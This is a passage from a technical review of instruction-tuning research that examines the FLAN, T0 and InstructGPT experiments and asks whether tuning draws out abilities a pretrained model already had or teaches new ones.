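Wei and colleagues also tuned smaller versions of LaMDA-PT, with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion and 68 billion parameters. On held-out clusters, tuning clearly helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse.

The FLAN paper suggests that learning about 40 tuning tasks may take up a small model's whole capacity and leave it worse at new tasks. A large model would have room to learn both the tasks and what instructions mean, and could then apply that understanding to new tasks.

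The same tuning data therefore helped some pretrained models and hurt others. This is evidence against the idea that the data themselves taught the held-out skills, and it suggests that tuning draws on something only the larger models had acquired in pretraining. But larger models might also learn more from the same examples, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

This finding weakens FLAN as evidence that tuned small models can beat large ones, since tuning did not help the small models in FLAN's own experiments. But the finding may not be general, as the T0 team found gains on held-out tasks with a model of only 3 billion parameters. *OPT-IML* (2022), a study of instruction tuning on Meta's OPT models, reports that tuning improved each of 15 tasks from FLAN's benchmark at both 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, with no sign of the jump that Wei and colleagues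 saw. This only partly contradicts FLAN, because 30 billion lies between FLAN's 8 and 68 billion, and the OPT tuning data included tasks related to some of the 15. *OPT-IML* also notes that the held-out clusters, model sizes and amount of pretraining differ too much to identify the cause.

The size experiment has a weakness, because the team used only one split of task clusters. In that experiment, untuned LaMDA-PT's zero-shot scores on reading comprehension and sentiment analysis fell as the model grew. The team points to similar drops in GPT-3, whose zero-shot score on BoolQ was lower for the 175-billion-parameter version than for the 13-billion one. It seems unlikely that the larger models were worse at reading, so a base model's zero-shot score can be a poor guide to its ability.

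### Removing the instructions

The ablation most relevant to what tuning teaches kept the datasets and desired answers and changed only the wording around them. In one version, the tuning data contained only inputs and answers, so a translation example was an English sentence followed by a French one, with no request to translate. In another, the input began with a label giving the kind of task and the dataset, such as a tag for translation into French.

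The first row is the average of the scores the paper reports for LaMDA-PT, the untuned model, on each dataset. The paper does not compare that average with the FLAN scores shown here, which are again averages over templates.

| Wording in tuning | Wording at test | Inference | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning (LaMDA-PT) | GPT-3's prompts | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 47.9 |
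| None | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 44.7 |
| Dataset label | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 53.5 |
| Dataset label | Dataset label | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 55.3 |
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 63.4 |

Full instruction tuning raised the score by about 15 points over the base model. Tuning on the same examples without instructions lowered it by about three points. Tuning with labels instead of instructions kept between a third and a half of the gain. The best inference score, 60.2, came from the model tuned with labels, but Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to its result on CommitmentBank, which has only 56 items.

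If tuning had worked by teaching general skills in reading or reasoning, the model should have picked up much of that from the bare inputs and answers, but it did not. The gains on new tasks depended on the model learning to connect a description of a task with the right way to do it. However, the model tuned without instructions first saw them at the test, and the unfamiliar format could have lowered its scores whatever it had learned. The model in the fourth row mostly avoids this problem because it was given labels in both tuning and testing, and it still scored about eight points below the model with full instruction tuning.

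Wei and colleagues start from the intuition that large language models already know a lot about the world and can do a range of language tasks, and they conclude that tuning teaches the model to follow instructions. On their account, tuning teaches a general way of using abilities that mostly came from pretraining. FLAN still failed to follow some instructions, such as giving the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead.

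### Trained prompts

The team also experimented with prompt tuning, which replaces written instructions with a short sequence of trained vectors, ten in this case, placed in front of the input. The model's parameters stay fixed, and because the vectors are not words, training can set them to whatever values work best. The team trained such prompts for both LaMDA-PT and FLAN, again using FLAN models that had been instruction-tuned without any tasks from the cluster under test.

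With only 32 labelled examples, FLAN scored 83.0% on RTE, while LaMDA-PT scored 52.4%, barely better than guessing. With the full training sets, LaMDA-PT reached 82.0% on RTE and 87.5% on CommitmentBank, close to FLAN's zero-shot scores with its best templates (84.1% and 83.9%). The base model's parameters had not changed, so the pretrained weights could support both tasks given the right input. However, the full RTE training set has more than 2,000 examples, and the input vectors may have carried some information about the task itself.

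The result was different on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing scores 50%. With a prompt trained on the full training set, LaMDA-PT reached only 54.9%, while FLAN reached 74.0%. Instruction tuning on other kinds of task had made this ability much easier to bring out. It may also have added part of the ability, or the prompt's ten trained vectors may have been too limited to bring it out in the base model.

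## T0: an 11-billion-parameter model against GPT-3

T0, with 11 billion parameters, is a better test than FLAN of whether a small tuned model can outperform a much larger untuned one. Sanh, Webson and colleagues also compared T0 with its untuned base model on the same prompts. The equivalent comparison for FLAN changed the prompts as well as the weights, so T0 comes closer to isolating the effect of tuning.

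### The model and the held-out tasks

T0 is built on Google's T5, which has an encoder that processes the whole input and a decoder that generates the output token by token. GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT have only a decoder. Google pretrained T5 on a trillion tokens of web text with masked language modelling, which deletes short stretches of a passage and trains the model to fill them in. This prepares a model poorly for generating ordinary text, so the T0 team started from T5+LM, a version that other researchers had trained on another 100 billion tokens with next-token prediction. Instruction tuning then trained the model only to produce the desired answers, not to predict the requests.

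Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries answered an open call for prompts. Their collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, an average of nearly 12 per dataset. Each prompt had to be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task, but otherwise the team encouraged variety. In one prompt for a paraphrase dataset, an administrator of the question site Quora explains that they can merge two posts if both ask the same thing, and asks whether to merge these two. Some prompts reverse the task, such as by asking for a document that fits a given summary.

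The team sorted 62 datasets into 12 kinds of task and tuned T0 on 39 of them. They held out four kinds of task: natural language inference, coreference, sentence completion, and word sense disambiguation (the skill that WiC tests). Unlike FLAN, T0 uses a single model for all four. The team also excluded from tuning every dataset that Brown and colleagues had used to test GPT-3. That removed BoolQ, a set of yes-no reading questions that may have given FLAN practice at something like inference.

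T0 separates tuning tasks from test tasks less strictly than FLAN in one respect, because Sanh and colleagues left paraphrase detection in the tuning data. They argue that inference holds in one direction and paraphrase in both. One of them read through Adversarial NLI and RTE and found almost no positive examples that were also paraphrases. They also cite an earlier finding that training on paraphrases before RTE lowered a model's RTE score. They concede that other overlaps are impossible to screen out, since some question-answering items amount to asking what a pronoun refers to.

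### Scoring without choosing prompts

Sanh and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep using only the tuning tasks. They then ran every prompt written for each held-out dataset and reported the median score, whereas Wei and colleagues had used labelled examples of the held-out tasks to choose prompts. GPT-3's scores come from one prompt per dataset, which Sanh and colleagues suspect, after their own re-test, was the best that OpenAI found by hand. The comparison is therefore probably somewhat unfair to T0.

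All of the T0 project's training runs, including trial runs, used about 250 billion tokens over 270 hours. The final T0 run took 27 hours, so it probably used roughly 25 billion tokens, about 2% of what its base model had already seen. FLAN was tuned for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 250 million tokens, a hundredth as many. T0 is therefore weaker evidence than FLAN that the tuning was too small to teach the held-out tasks, because 25 billion tokens of worked tasks could have taught the model a lot.

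### Scores on the 11 datasets

The table gives accuracy in percent. The scores for T0 and its base model are medians over prompts, and GPT-3's are zero-shot.

| Dataset | Guessing | GPT-3, 175 billion | Untuned base, 11 billion | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 33.3 | 35.4 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
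| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 42.4 |
| CommitmentBank | 33.3 | 46.4 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| RTE | 50 | 63.5 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
| COPA (sentence completion) | 50 | 91.0 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 |
| StoryCloze (sentence completion) | 50 | 83.2 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 25 | 78.9 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 |
| WSC (coreference) | 50 | 65.4 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
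| Winogrande (coreference) | 50 | 70.2 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
| WiC (word sense) | 50 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 |

Sanh and colleagues count T0 as matching or beating GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets. The inference results are the strongest part of that count because the untuned base scored below GPT-3 on all five inference sets and T0 scored above it. A better starting model cannot explain these wins, though it could partly explain FLAN's wins on RTE and Adversarial NLI. T0's largest inference gain is on CommitmentBank, but that test is very small.

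The other results in the count are weaker evidence. T0 is a fraction of a point behind GPT-3 on COPA and a full point behind on WSC, but both are counted as matches. The two models were also tested differently on WSC. Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 name the person or thing that the pronoun referred to, while most of the T0 prompts offer a candidate and ask whether it is the right one, so random guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 65 is therefore harder to reach in GPT-3's version.

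GPT-3's published zero-shot score on WiC is zero. Guessing would score about 50%, so the zero must come from how OpenAI posed the questions or interpreted GPT-3's answers, and beating it isn't evidence that T0 is better at the task. T0 scored 57.2%, only about seven points above guessing.

Sanh and colleagues also left out LAMBADA, a dataset on which T0 did badly. It tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, which is plain next-token prediction. T0 got 18.7% right on the standard version and 40.5% in the form OpenAI had used, while the GPT-3 model of similar size, with 13 billion parameters, got 72.5%. They left it out because its format is unlike that of the other completion tests, and because Brown and colleagues estimated that 57% of its test items appeared in GPT-3's training text. These reasons are fair, but readers comparing the two models should know that the 9 out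 of 11 result excludes this twelfth dataset.

### What the untuned base could do

The untuned base scored close to guessing on almost everything, which makes T0's gains look large. On StoryCloze, for example, accuracy rose from 49% to 95%. But the base's scores may be too low. The smallest GPT-3, with 125 million parameters, got 63.3% on StoryCloze zero-shot. The base has nearly a hundred times as many parameters and was pretrained on more text, so it should also do better than guessing at choosing the right ending for a four-sentence story.

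More likely, the test understated what the base model could do, because it used zero-shot instructions, which base models handle badly. LaMDA-PT had scored 79.5% on StoryCloze with prompts closer to ordinary text. T0's matched comparison is cleaner than FLAN's in that only the parameters change, but it tests the base model with prompts that suit it poorly. The jump from chance to 95% is therefore at least as consistent with an ability the base model already had as with one that training added.

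Natural language inference is different, because the GPT-3 models smaller than 175 billion parameters scored at chance on Adversarial NLI even with worked examples. Nobody had shown that a base model of 11 billion parameters could do the task at all, and T0 scored somewhat above chance, at 39% to 45%.

### The two exceptions

T0 scored well below GPT-3 on HellaSwag and Winogrande. Sanh and colleagues reran T0 on both datasets without instructions to test Wei and colleagues' conjecture that instructions are redundant on such tasks.

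Dropping the instruction from the HellaSwag prompts raised T0's median accuracy from 33.65% to 57.93%, about the same as FLAN's. No parameter changed, so the model could already do far better than its first score showed. This reverses the usual pattern, since a model tuned on instructions did better without them. GPT-3 was still 21 points ahead, so only about half of the gap came from wording. On Winogrande, dropping the instruction made little difference (62.15%), and the remaining gap looks like a real difference in ability between the two models.

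This gap closes when HellaSwag itself is in the tuning data. T0+, a later version that the team also trained on GPT-3's test datasets, scored 85.8%. As the team notes, that score doesn't measure performance on held-out tasks, but it does show that an 11-billion-parameter model can have the skill.

### BIG-bench

To test T0 further from its tuning data, the team used 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that many researchers built to be hard for language models. The tasks include working out the order of a row of objects, solving logic puzzles and telling true statements from common misconceptions. BIG-bench's maintainers supplied one prompt per task and scores for several Google language models, the largest about six times the size of T0. On every task except StrategyQA, at least one version of T0 beat all the Google models.

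T0 did better than its untuned base on all 14 tasks, but the gains varied widely. Its score rose from 31.0% to 55.4% on logical deduction and from 38.3% to 64.7% on a fact-checking task called Vitamin C. The gain was less than two points on misconceptions, StrategyQA, syllogisms and a pronoun task called Winowhy. Some of the tests are also very small. The scores on one called Novel Concepts are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that T0 improved from 9.4% to 15.6% by answering five questions correctly instead of three.

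The tuning data seems unlikely to have taught the model to deduce the order of a row of objects, so the logical deduction result is good evidence of transfer. But two versions tuned on more datasets did worse on this task, scoring 44.2% and 43.6%. If tuning steadily uncovered a fixed ability, adding datasets should not have lowered the score.

### More prompts and more datasets

Unlike Wei and colleagues, Sanh and colleagues found that the number of prompts per dataset mattered. They trained versions of T0 on the same datasets for the same number of steps, using one prompt per dataset, an average of 5.7, or the full average of 8, which includes the reversed tasks. One prompt per dataset already gave much of the gain, raising the median on RTE from 51.8% to 79.2%. Going from one prompt to 5.7 raised the median on 8 of the 11 datasets, and adding the reversed tasks raised it on 9. On CommitmentBank,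 the median was 50.9% with one prompt, 64.3% with 5.7 and 78.6% with 8.

Up to the 5.7 mark, only the wording varies while the underlying questions and answers stay the same, so a model that improves is presumably learning to understand requests. The reversed tasks, by contrast, give the model new practice in writing a passage to fit an answer.

The effect of tuning on more datasets is less clear than the paper suggests. Sanh and colleagues compare T0 (39 datasets) with T0+ (49) and T0++ (55), and write that the median rose at each step on all five inference sets, the only ones held out from all three versions. But in their full table of results, the median fell from T0 to T0+ on three of the five sets, including a drop from 81.2% to 65.0% on RTE. T0++ did better than both on all five, with 84.8% on RTE, but its tuning data included BoolQ, so some of its improvement may come from practice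 on a similar task, which the main T0 model avoided.

*Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (2022) tested T0 and untuned T5 with prompts shared across tasks, so a model might get an inference question in a prompt written for another task. T0 was ahead on CommitmentBank, 55.4% to 21.4%, and on RTE, 59.2% to 52.9%. Both models were at chance on Adversarial NLI, and the untuned model was ahead on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and on a set of sales negotiations from Craigslist. T0's Adversarial NLI scores in that test are close to those of the 3-billion-parameter version, so the results may be weak evidence about the larger one. Even so, T0's advantage shrinks when the wording is odd, so it is smaller than the headline scores suggest.

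### Induced or unlocked

Wei and colleagues described tuning as a way for a model to use what it had already learned in pretraining. Sanh and colleagues instead begin with the hypothesis that large language models can do new tasks because pretraining is already a kind of multitask learning. A web forum is full of questions followed by answers, and a trivia site is in effect a supervised training set for answering questions from memory. Sanh and colleagues suspect that such material accounts for much of what GPT-3 can do zero-shot. If so, a team can write the tasks out explicitly and train on them, rather than rely on an enormous corpus to include them by accident, and a much smaller model should then generalize as well.

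On this account, tuning is a concentrated form of the same training that produced the abilities. Tuning would then have induced, or at least completed, T0's ability on a new task, and GPT-3's size would be a less efficient way to get the same ability. The paper accordingly presents its method as an alternative to unsupervised pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues later wrote of "unlocking" what GPT-3 could already do, which is nearly the opposite emphasis.

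The T0 experiments do not show whether training on prompts created the ability to do new tasks or drew out an ability the pretrained model already had. The team calls this training an "alternative" to unsupervised pretraining, which is too strong, because every T0 model started from a base pretrained on over a trillion tokens, and the team did not tune an untrained network on the same tasks. The team also declined to explain why prompts help. It cites work that casts doubt on the common explanation, that models come to understand prompts as instructions, including a paper by Webson, one of its own lead authors. It claims only that prompts are a convenient format for multitask training and that it observed that training on them helps with held-out tasks.

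The experiments show that the pretrained model matters a good deal. The 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions were tuned on the same data, but on Adversarial NLI the smaller one stayed at chance while the larger one gained between 6 and 12 points over the untuned base. As with FLAN's size experiment, this suggests that the ability to do inference did not come from the tuning data alone, though the larger model may have learned more from the same examples.

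### The disagreement over small models

FLAN and T0 produced conflicting results on whether instruction tuning helps small models. It hurt performance at 8 billion parameters in FLAN but improved it at 3 billion in T0. The 3-billion-parameter T0 beat GPT-3, which is 58 times its size, on CommitmentBank, RTE and StoryCloze.

The 3-billion-parameter T0's results are less consistent than that suggests. Its median is within a point of the untuned 11-billion-parameter base model's on 6 of the 11 datasets, and all its clear gains are on the other five. The comparison is with the larger base model because the full table has no scores for an untuned 3-billion-parameter model.

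Sanh and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with FLAN's results. The first is that T5 has an encoder and learned to fill gaps in text before it learned to predict the next token, whereas LaMDA-PT learned only to predict the next token. They cite several earlier studies in which masked language modelling was a much more effective way to pretrain. The second is that T0's prompts were longer and more inventive than FLAN's. They think this could also explain why extra prompts helped T0 and not FLAN. They left testing both ideas to later work.

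At least two other differences could matter. T0 was tuned on something like a hundred times as many tokens as FLAN, and the two papers had different baselines. T0's untuned base model was already near chance on most datasets, so tuning had little room to make it worse. FLAN's untuned models had prompts that suited them better, and the small ones scored reasonably well, so tuning had more room to hurt them. The choice of baseline alone may account for some of the harm in the FLAN paper and some of the gain in the T0 paper.

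The FLAN paper cites a result suggesting that its own finding was not general. Another team had tuned BART, a 140-million-parameter model, on instructions together with worked examples, and it then did better on unseen tasks, which Wei and colleagues call promising. BART, like T5, has an encoder and a decoder, so the result also fits the architecture explanation.

### What later work found

Most work in 2022 and 2023 supported T0's result. In 2022, Wang and colleagues published *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a collection of 1,616 tasks with expert-written instructions, and used it to tune Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter T5. Tk-Instruct beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by more than 9 points on held-out tasks from the collection. InstructGPT had also been tuned to follow instructions, so a lack of instruction tuning in the larger model cannot explain the result. But Tk-Instruct,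 unlike InstructGPT, had trained on hundreds of tasks in the collection's format.

Chung and colleagues at Google ran a more direct test the same year in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*. They tuned T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion, on about 1,800 tasks. The tuned models, Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, outperformed their untuned versions on held-out benchmarks at every size. The 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat untuned PaLM by 9.4% on average, and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 beat the untuned 62-billion-parameter PaLM on some of the harder BIG-bench tasks.

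Like LaMDA-PT, PaLM has only a decoder and learned by next-token prediction, yet its 8-billion-parameter version improved with tuning, whereas FLAN's got worse. A small model can therefore benefit without an encoder or masked language modelling, although either may still help. The biggest change since FLAN was in the tuning data, which grew from about 40 tasks to about 1,800 and now included worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. This is evidence against the capacity explanation, because if 40 tasks were enough to use up an 8-billion-parameter model's capacity, 1,800 should have made it perform even worse.

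The early peak of the smallest T5 in the 2023 Flan Collection study gives that explanation a little support. Learning many tasks may crowd something out below a certain size, but that size is far below 8 billion parameters. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) summarizes the literature as finding benefits from 77 million to 540 billion parameters, across different architectures and pretraining objectives. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches FLAN's result and the capacity explanation without the later findings.

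More recent experiments are narrower. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) tuned Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 instructions. Scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, which rates answers to general requests, rose with the amount of data at all three sizes. The study tested a method for choosing instructions, and it compares different amounts of tuning without comparing tuned models to untuned ones.

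*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) is more relevant. It compared tuned models with base models steered only by a carefully written prompt, and found that small models generally lost more performance without tuning than larger ones did. The gap between tuned and prompted models was wide for Llama 3.2 at 1 billion parameters and narrow for EuroLLM at 1.7 billion, so the particular model matters as well as its size. On this evidence, small models need tuning most, which is roughly the reverse of what FLAN's experiment implied.

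That weakens the argument for latent ability based on FLAN's size threshold. Without the threshold, the argument has to depend on how much each model gains from the same data, as with the two sizes of T0 on Adversarial NLI.

*CLASS-IT* (2025) tuned tiny models that had learned from about as much language as a child might meet. Tuning helped somewhat when the models were then trained further on a particular task, but it did not clearly improve their zero-shot results, and the tuned models did not consistently beat the untuned ones despite having seen more data. The latent-ability view would predict this, because a model with very little pretraining has little ability for tuning to bring out. However, the tests mostly covered grammar and basic facts. The study did not measure how well the models held a conversation or wrote text on request, where instruction tuning would be most likely to help.

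## InstructGPT: what raters preferred, and what preference shows

The FLAN and T0 teams mostly used datasets with right answers, whereas Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly by having people compare outputs and say which they preferred. A rater may prefer an output because it is correct, because it attempts the request when the other doesn't, or because it reads well. The small model's win over GPT-3 is therefore evidence about ability only to the extent that raters preferred its outputs for being correct.

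### An earlier result on summaries

OpenAI had found something similar two years earlier on a single task. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They first fine-tuned the models on summaries that the posts' writers had added. They then collected about 65,000 human judgements on pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on these judgements, and used reinforcement learning to train the models towards the kind of summaries people chose.

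Raters preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, 43% of the time. Both models had been trained to summarize, so the larger one did not lose by misunderstanding the request. Stiennon and colleagues attribute the difference to the training target. Imitation rewards a model for reproducing human summaries, good or bad, while feedback rewards it for writing summaries people judge to be good.

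Raters preferred the feedback models' summaries partly because they were longer and could cover more of the post. Among the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the gap in preference between the feedback model and the imitation model. With length held equal, raters still chose the larger feedback model's summaries about 65% of the time over the ones users wrote.

### The three steps

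InstructGPT extends this method from summaries to almost any request a user might type. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, using a small fraction of the computation it took to pretrain GPT-3.

The first step, fine-tuning on the contractors' own responses, used 12,725 training prompts. About 40 contractors wrote 11,295 of them, and OpenAI customers wrote the other 1,430. The team trained the model on this data for 16 passes. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting contractor responses it had not trained on, but raters increasingly preferred its outputs.

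For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,207 prompts, mostly from customers. A ranking of four outputs gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The team trained the reward model on these pairs with the loss

loss = −average over pairs of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the output the contractor preferred, y_l is the other output, and r is the reward model's score. If the two scores are equal, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output scores two points higher, the predicted probability that the contractor prefers it is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the loss, so the team set the average score of the contractors' own responses to zero.

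The reward model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not in its training data. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the model predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would have. The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three sizes of InstructGPT, so the smallest was trained on scores from a model more than four times its size.

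The third step used 31,144 customer prompts with no human responses. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the parameters to increase

average of { r(x, y) − β log[q(y) / s(y)] } + γ × average of log q(pretraining text)

The tuned model gives output y the probability q(y), and the supervised model from the first step gives it s(y). The β term is the drift penalty from the derivation of tuning as reweighting, but it measures drift from the supervised model instead of base GPT-3. Reinforcement learning therefore reweights a model that has already had some tuning.

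The team set β to 0.02, which is a weak penalty. By the earlier formula, when one output's reward is only 0.14 higher than another's, the ideal solution multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1,000. The reward model predicts that raters would prefer the higher-reward output just 53% of the time at that difference. Training all the way to the ideal solution would therefore turn a barely noticeable preference into near certainty, though a run of 256,000 outputs probably stops well short of that. Raters scored models poorly both when β was zero and when it was 2.

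The γ term mixes GPT-3's original kind of training text into the fine-tuning, because models trained without it got worse on several public datasets. The team used eight pretraining examples for every output the model wrote, or about two million. "InstructGPT" means the version trained with this mix. Making β a hundred times larger did not prevent these declines in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the pretraining text itself helped, beyond keeping the model close to its starting point.

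### The prompts and the raters

Customers had typed their prompts into a web page for trying out earlier InstructGPT models. Nearly half the prompts were requests for a piece of writing, and the rest included open questions (12%), brainstorming (11%) and chat (8%). In the paper's examples, a user asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, or for a short story in which a bear befriends a seal at the beach.

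The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had not used for tuning. This stops a model from scoring well by remembering a particular customer's prompts, but the new customers made the same kinds of requests as the old ones. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues removed whole types of task from the tuning data before testing on them, but the InstructGPT evaluation did not do this. Its ratings measure how well tuning prepared a model for familiar kinds of requests, so they only weakly support the premise that small tuned models outperform much larger untuned ones on tasks outside the tuning data.

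Prompts written for tuned models might also suit GPT-3 poorly, so the team repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself, which are less often phrased as instructions. The results did not change significantly.

The contractors judged outputs on whether they were helpful, truthful and harmless. For most tasks, their instructions ranked truth and harmlessness above helpfulness. In borderline cases, contractors were to choose the output they would rather get from a customer assistant. Most of the ratings came from people who had also helped produce the training data, but a second group of contractors, who had not, preferred InstructGPT about as often.

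### The 1.3-billion-parameter result

The headline claim is based on how often raters preferred each model's outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters won more of these comparisons than 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

This comparison is indirect, because raters judged the small model and GPT-3 against a third model. All the head-to-head results that Ouyang and colleagues report for users' prompts are between models with 175 billion parameters. The paper's abstract describes the small model's outputs as "preferred" to GPT-3's, but more accurately, they did better than GPT-3's in comparisons with the third model.

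Indirect comparisons can mislead if raters value different things in different pairings. Suppose a chatty model and a curt one are each compared with the supervised model, whose outputs are short and correct. Raters might favor the chatty model more often in those comparisons, yet prefer the curt one when the two are compared directly. Such a reversal would be surprising here, given how often base GPT-3 fails to attempt a request at all, but the published ratings don't give the exact margin between the two models.

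Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. The two models have the same pretraining and number of parameters, so the difference comes from the tuning.

### What a good prompt could do

The few-shot prompt was a fixed text placed before each user's request to make GPT-3 treat the request as an instruction. Two team members, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, competed to find the best one. Each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and came up with his two best candidates. One of Almeida's won because its outputs scored highest with the reward model on a set of validation prompts.

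With this prefix in front of GPT-3, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%. An even match would be 50%, so the prefix closed 14 of the 35 points, or 40% of the gap. In log odds, the scale the reward model uses, it closed just under half.

The prefix changed none of GPT-3's parameters, so this share of the improvement is elicitation by any definition, and it fits OpenAI's description of tuning as unlocking what GPT-3 could already do. Two people working for an hour each probably did not find the best possible prefix, so the true share could be higher. But they chose the winner with a reward model trained on thousands of human rankings, so the contractors' preferences influenced the choice.

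The rest of the gap closed in two stages. Raters preferred the supervised models to prompted GPT-3, and the models trained with reinforcement learning to the supervised ones. We can't tell from the ratings whether these later gains also came from abilities GPT-3 already had, which were just harder to bring out with a prefix.

### GPT-3 tuned on FLAN and T0 data

FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT started from three different base models, so their tuning data is hard to compare. Ouyang and colleagues removed that difference by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN data and, separately, on the data for T0++, the largest T0 collection. T0++ has 96 million examples and FLAN has 1.2 million, so the team used about a million from each.

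The team also picked the version of each model that the InstructGPT reward model scored highest, so both should have had a good chance of pleasing the raters. FLAN's reward stopped rising after about 400,000 training examples, so more training would probably not have helped.

On customers' prompts, raters scored the FLAN-tuned and T0-tuned models higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with the prefix. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-tuned model 78% of the time and to the T0-tuned model 79% of the time. The two models won only 30% and 27% of their comparisons against the supervised baseline, so the paper understates the gap when it calls them slightly worse.

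Training on a million examples from academic datasets helped these users about as much as adding one well-chosen prefix, while training on the contractors' 13,000 demonstrations helped considerably more. Ouyang and colleagues offer two reasons. Academic datasets favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up about 18% of customers' use, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Such datasets also can't easily match the variety of real users' requests.

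The content of the tuning data evidently matters. If instruction tuning only taught a model to respond to a request instead of continuing the text, any large set of instructions should have worked. The contractors' demonstrations may have drawn out abilities that short answers to exam-style questions don't use, such as writing a whole story, or they may have taught the model the length and manner that raters like. A preference score can't distinguish between these explanations.

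The same numbers can be used to check the indirect comparison behind the 1.3-billion result. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the baseline. If preferences followed the reward model's formula exactly, that figure and the 30% and 27% would imply that InstructGPT beats the FLAN-tuned model about 87% of the time and the T0-tuned one about 88%. In direct comparisons, it won 78% and 79% of the time. The indirect method picked the right winner both times but overstated the win rate by nine points, which is a reason to trust the direction of the 1.3-billion result more than its size.

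### Tests with right answers

Ouyang and colleagues also ran their models on public datasets, where scores do not depend on raters' preferences. The table shows zero-shot results, and higher is better in every row. Ouyang and colleagues used their own prompts, so their GPT-3 scores differ somewhat from those Brown and colleagues published.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | 175 billion, RLHF without pretraining mix | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
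|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| RTE (inference) | 52.7 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| SST (film review sentiment) | 59.2 | 81.2 | 89.8 | 92.0 | 90.0 |

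Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but it scores below GPT-3 in every row. It also scores lower on two further tests, one of pronouns and one of questions in a conversation, and on all eight tests when the prompt includes worked examples. It scores higher on word overlap with reference summaries of news articles. Summarization is a writing task, the kind on which human feedback had already worked well.

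The smaller model is therefore not more capable than GPT-3 in the sense that FLAN and T0 tested. Its results were mixed even against untuned GPT-3 of the same size. Tuning greatly raised its score on film reviews, made almost no difference on HellaSwag and RTE, and lowered its scores on the reading tests and translation.

At 175 billion parameters, reinforcement learning without the pretraining mix lowered scores by more than 20 points on SQuAD and about 15 points on translation, and it halved the DROP score. The team calls such losses an alignment tax, meaning the ability a model loses when it is trained to do what people want. Adding the mix recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and raised the HellaSwag score slightly above GPT-3's, but it hardly helped on DROP.

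However, some of this loss may come from how the models phrase their answers. The DROP and SQuAD scores measure how closely the model's words match a short expected answer, such as an age range. A model trained to please raters might give the right answer in a full sentence and lose marks for it. With four worked passages in the prompt, InstructGPT scores 33.3 on DROP against GPT-3's 35.3, and the two are level at about 70 on SQuAD. The ability mostly survived tuning, but the zero-shot prompt had become worse at eliciting it. The version without the mix stayed well behind on both tests even with worked examples, so it probably did lose some of the ability.

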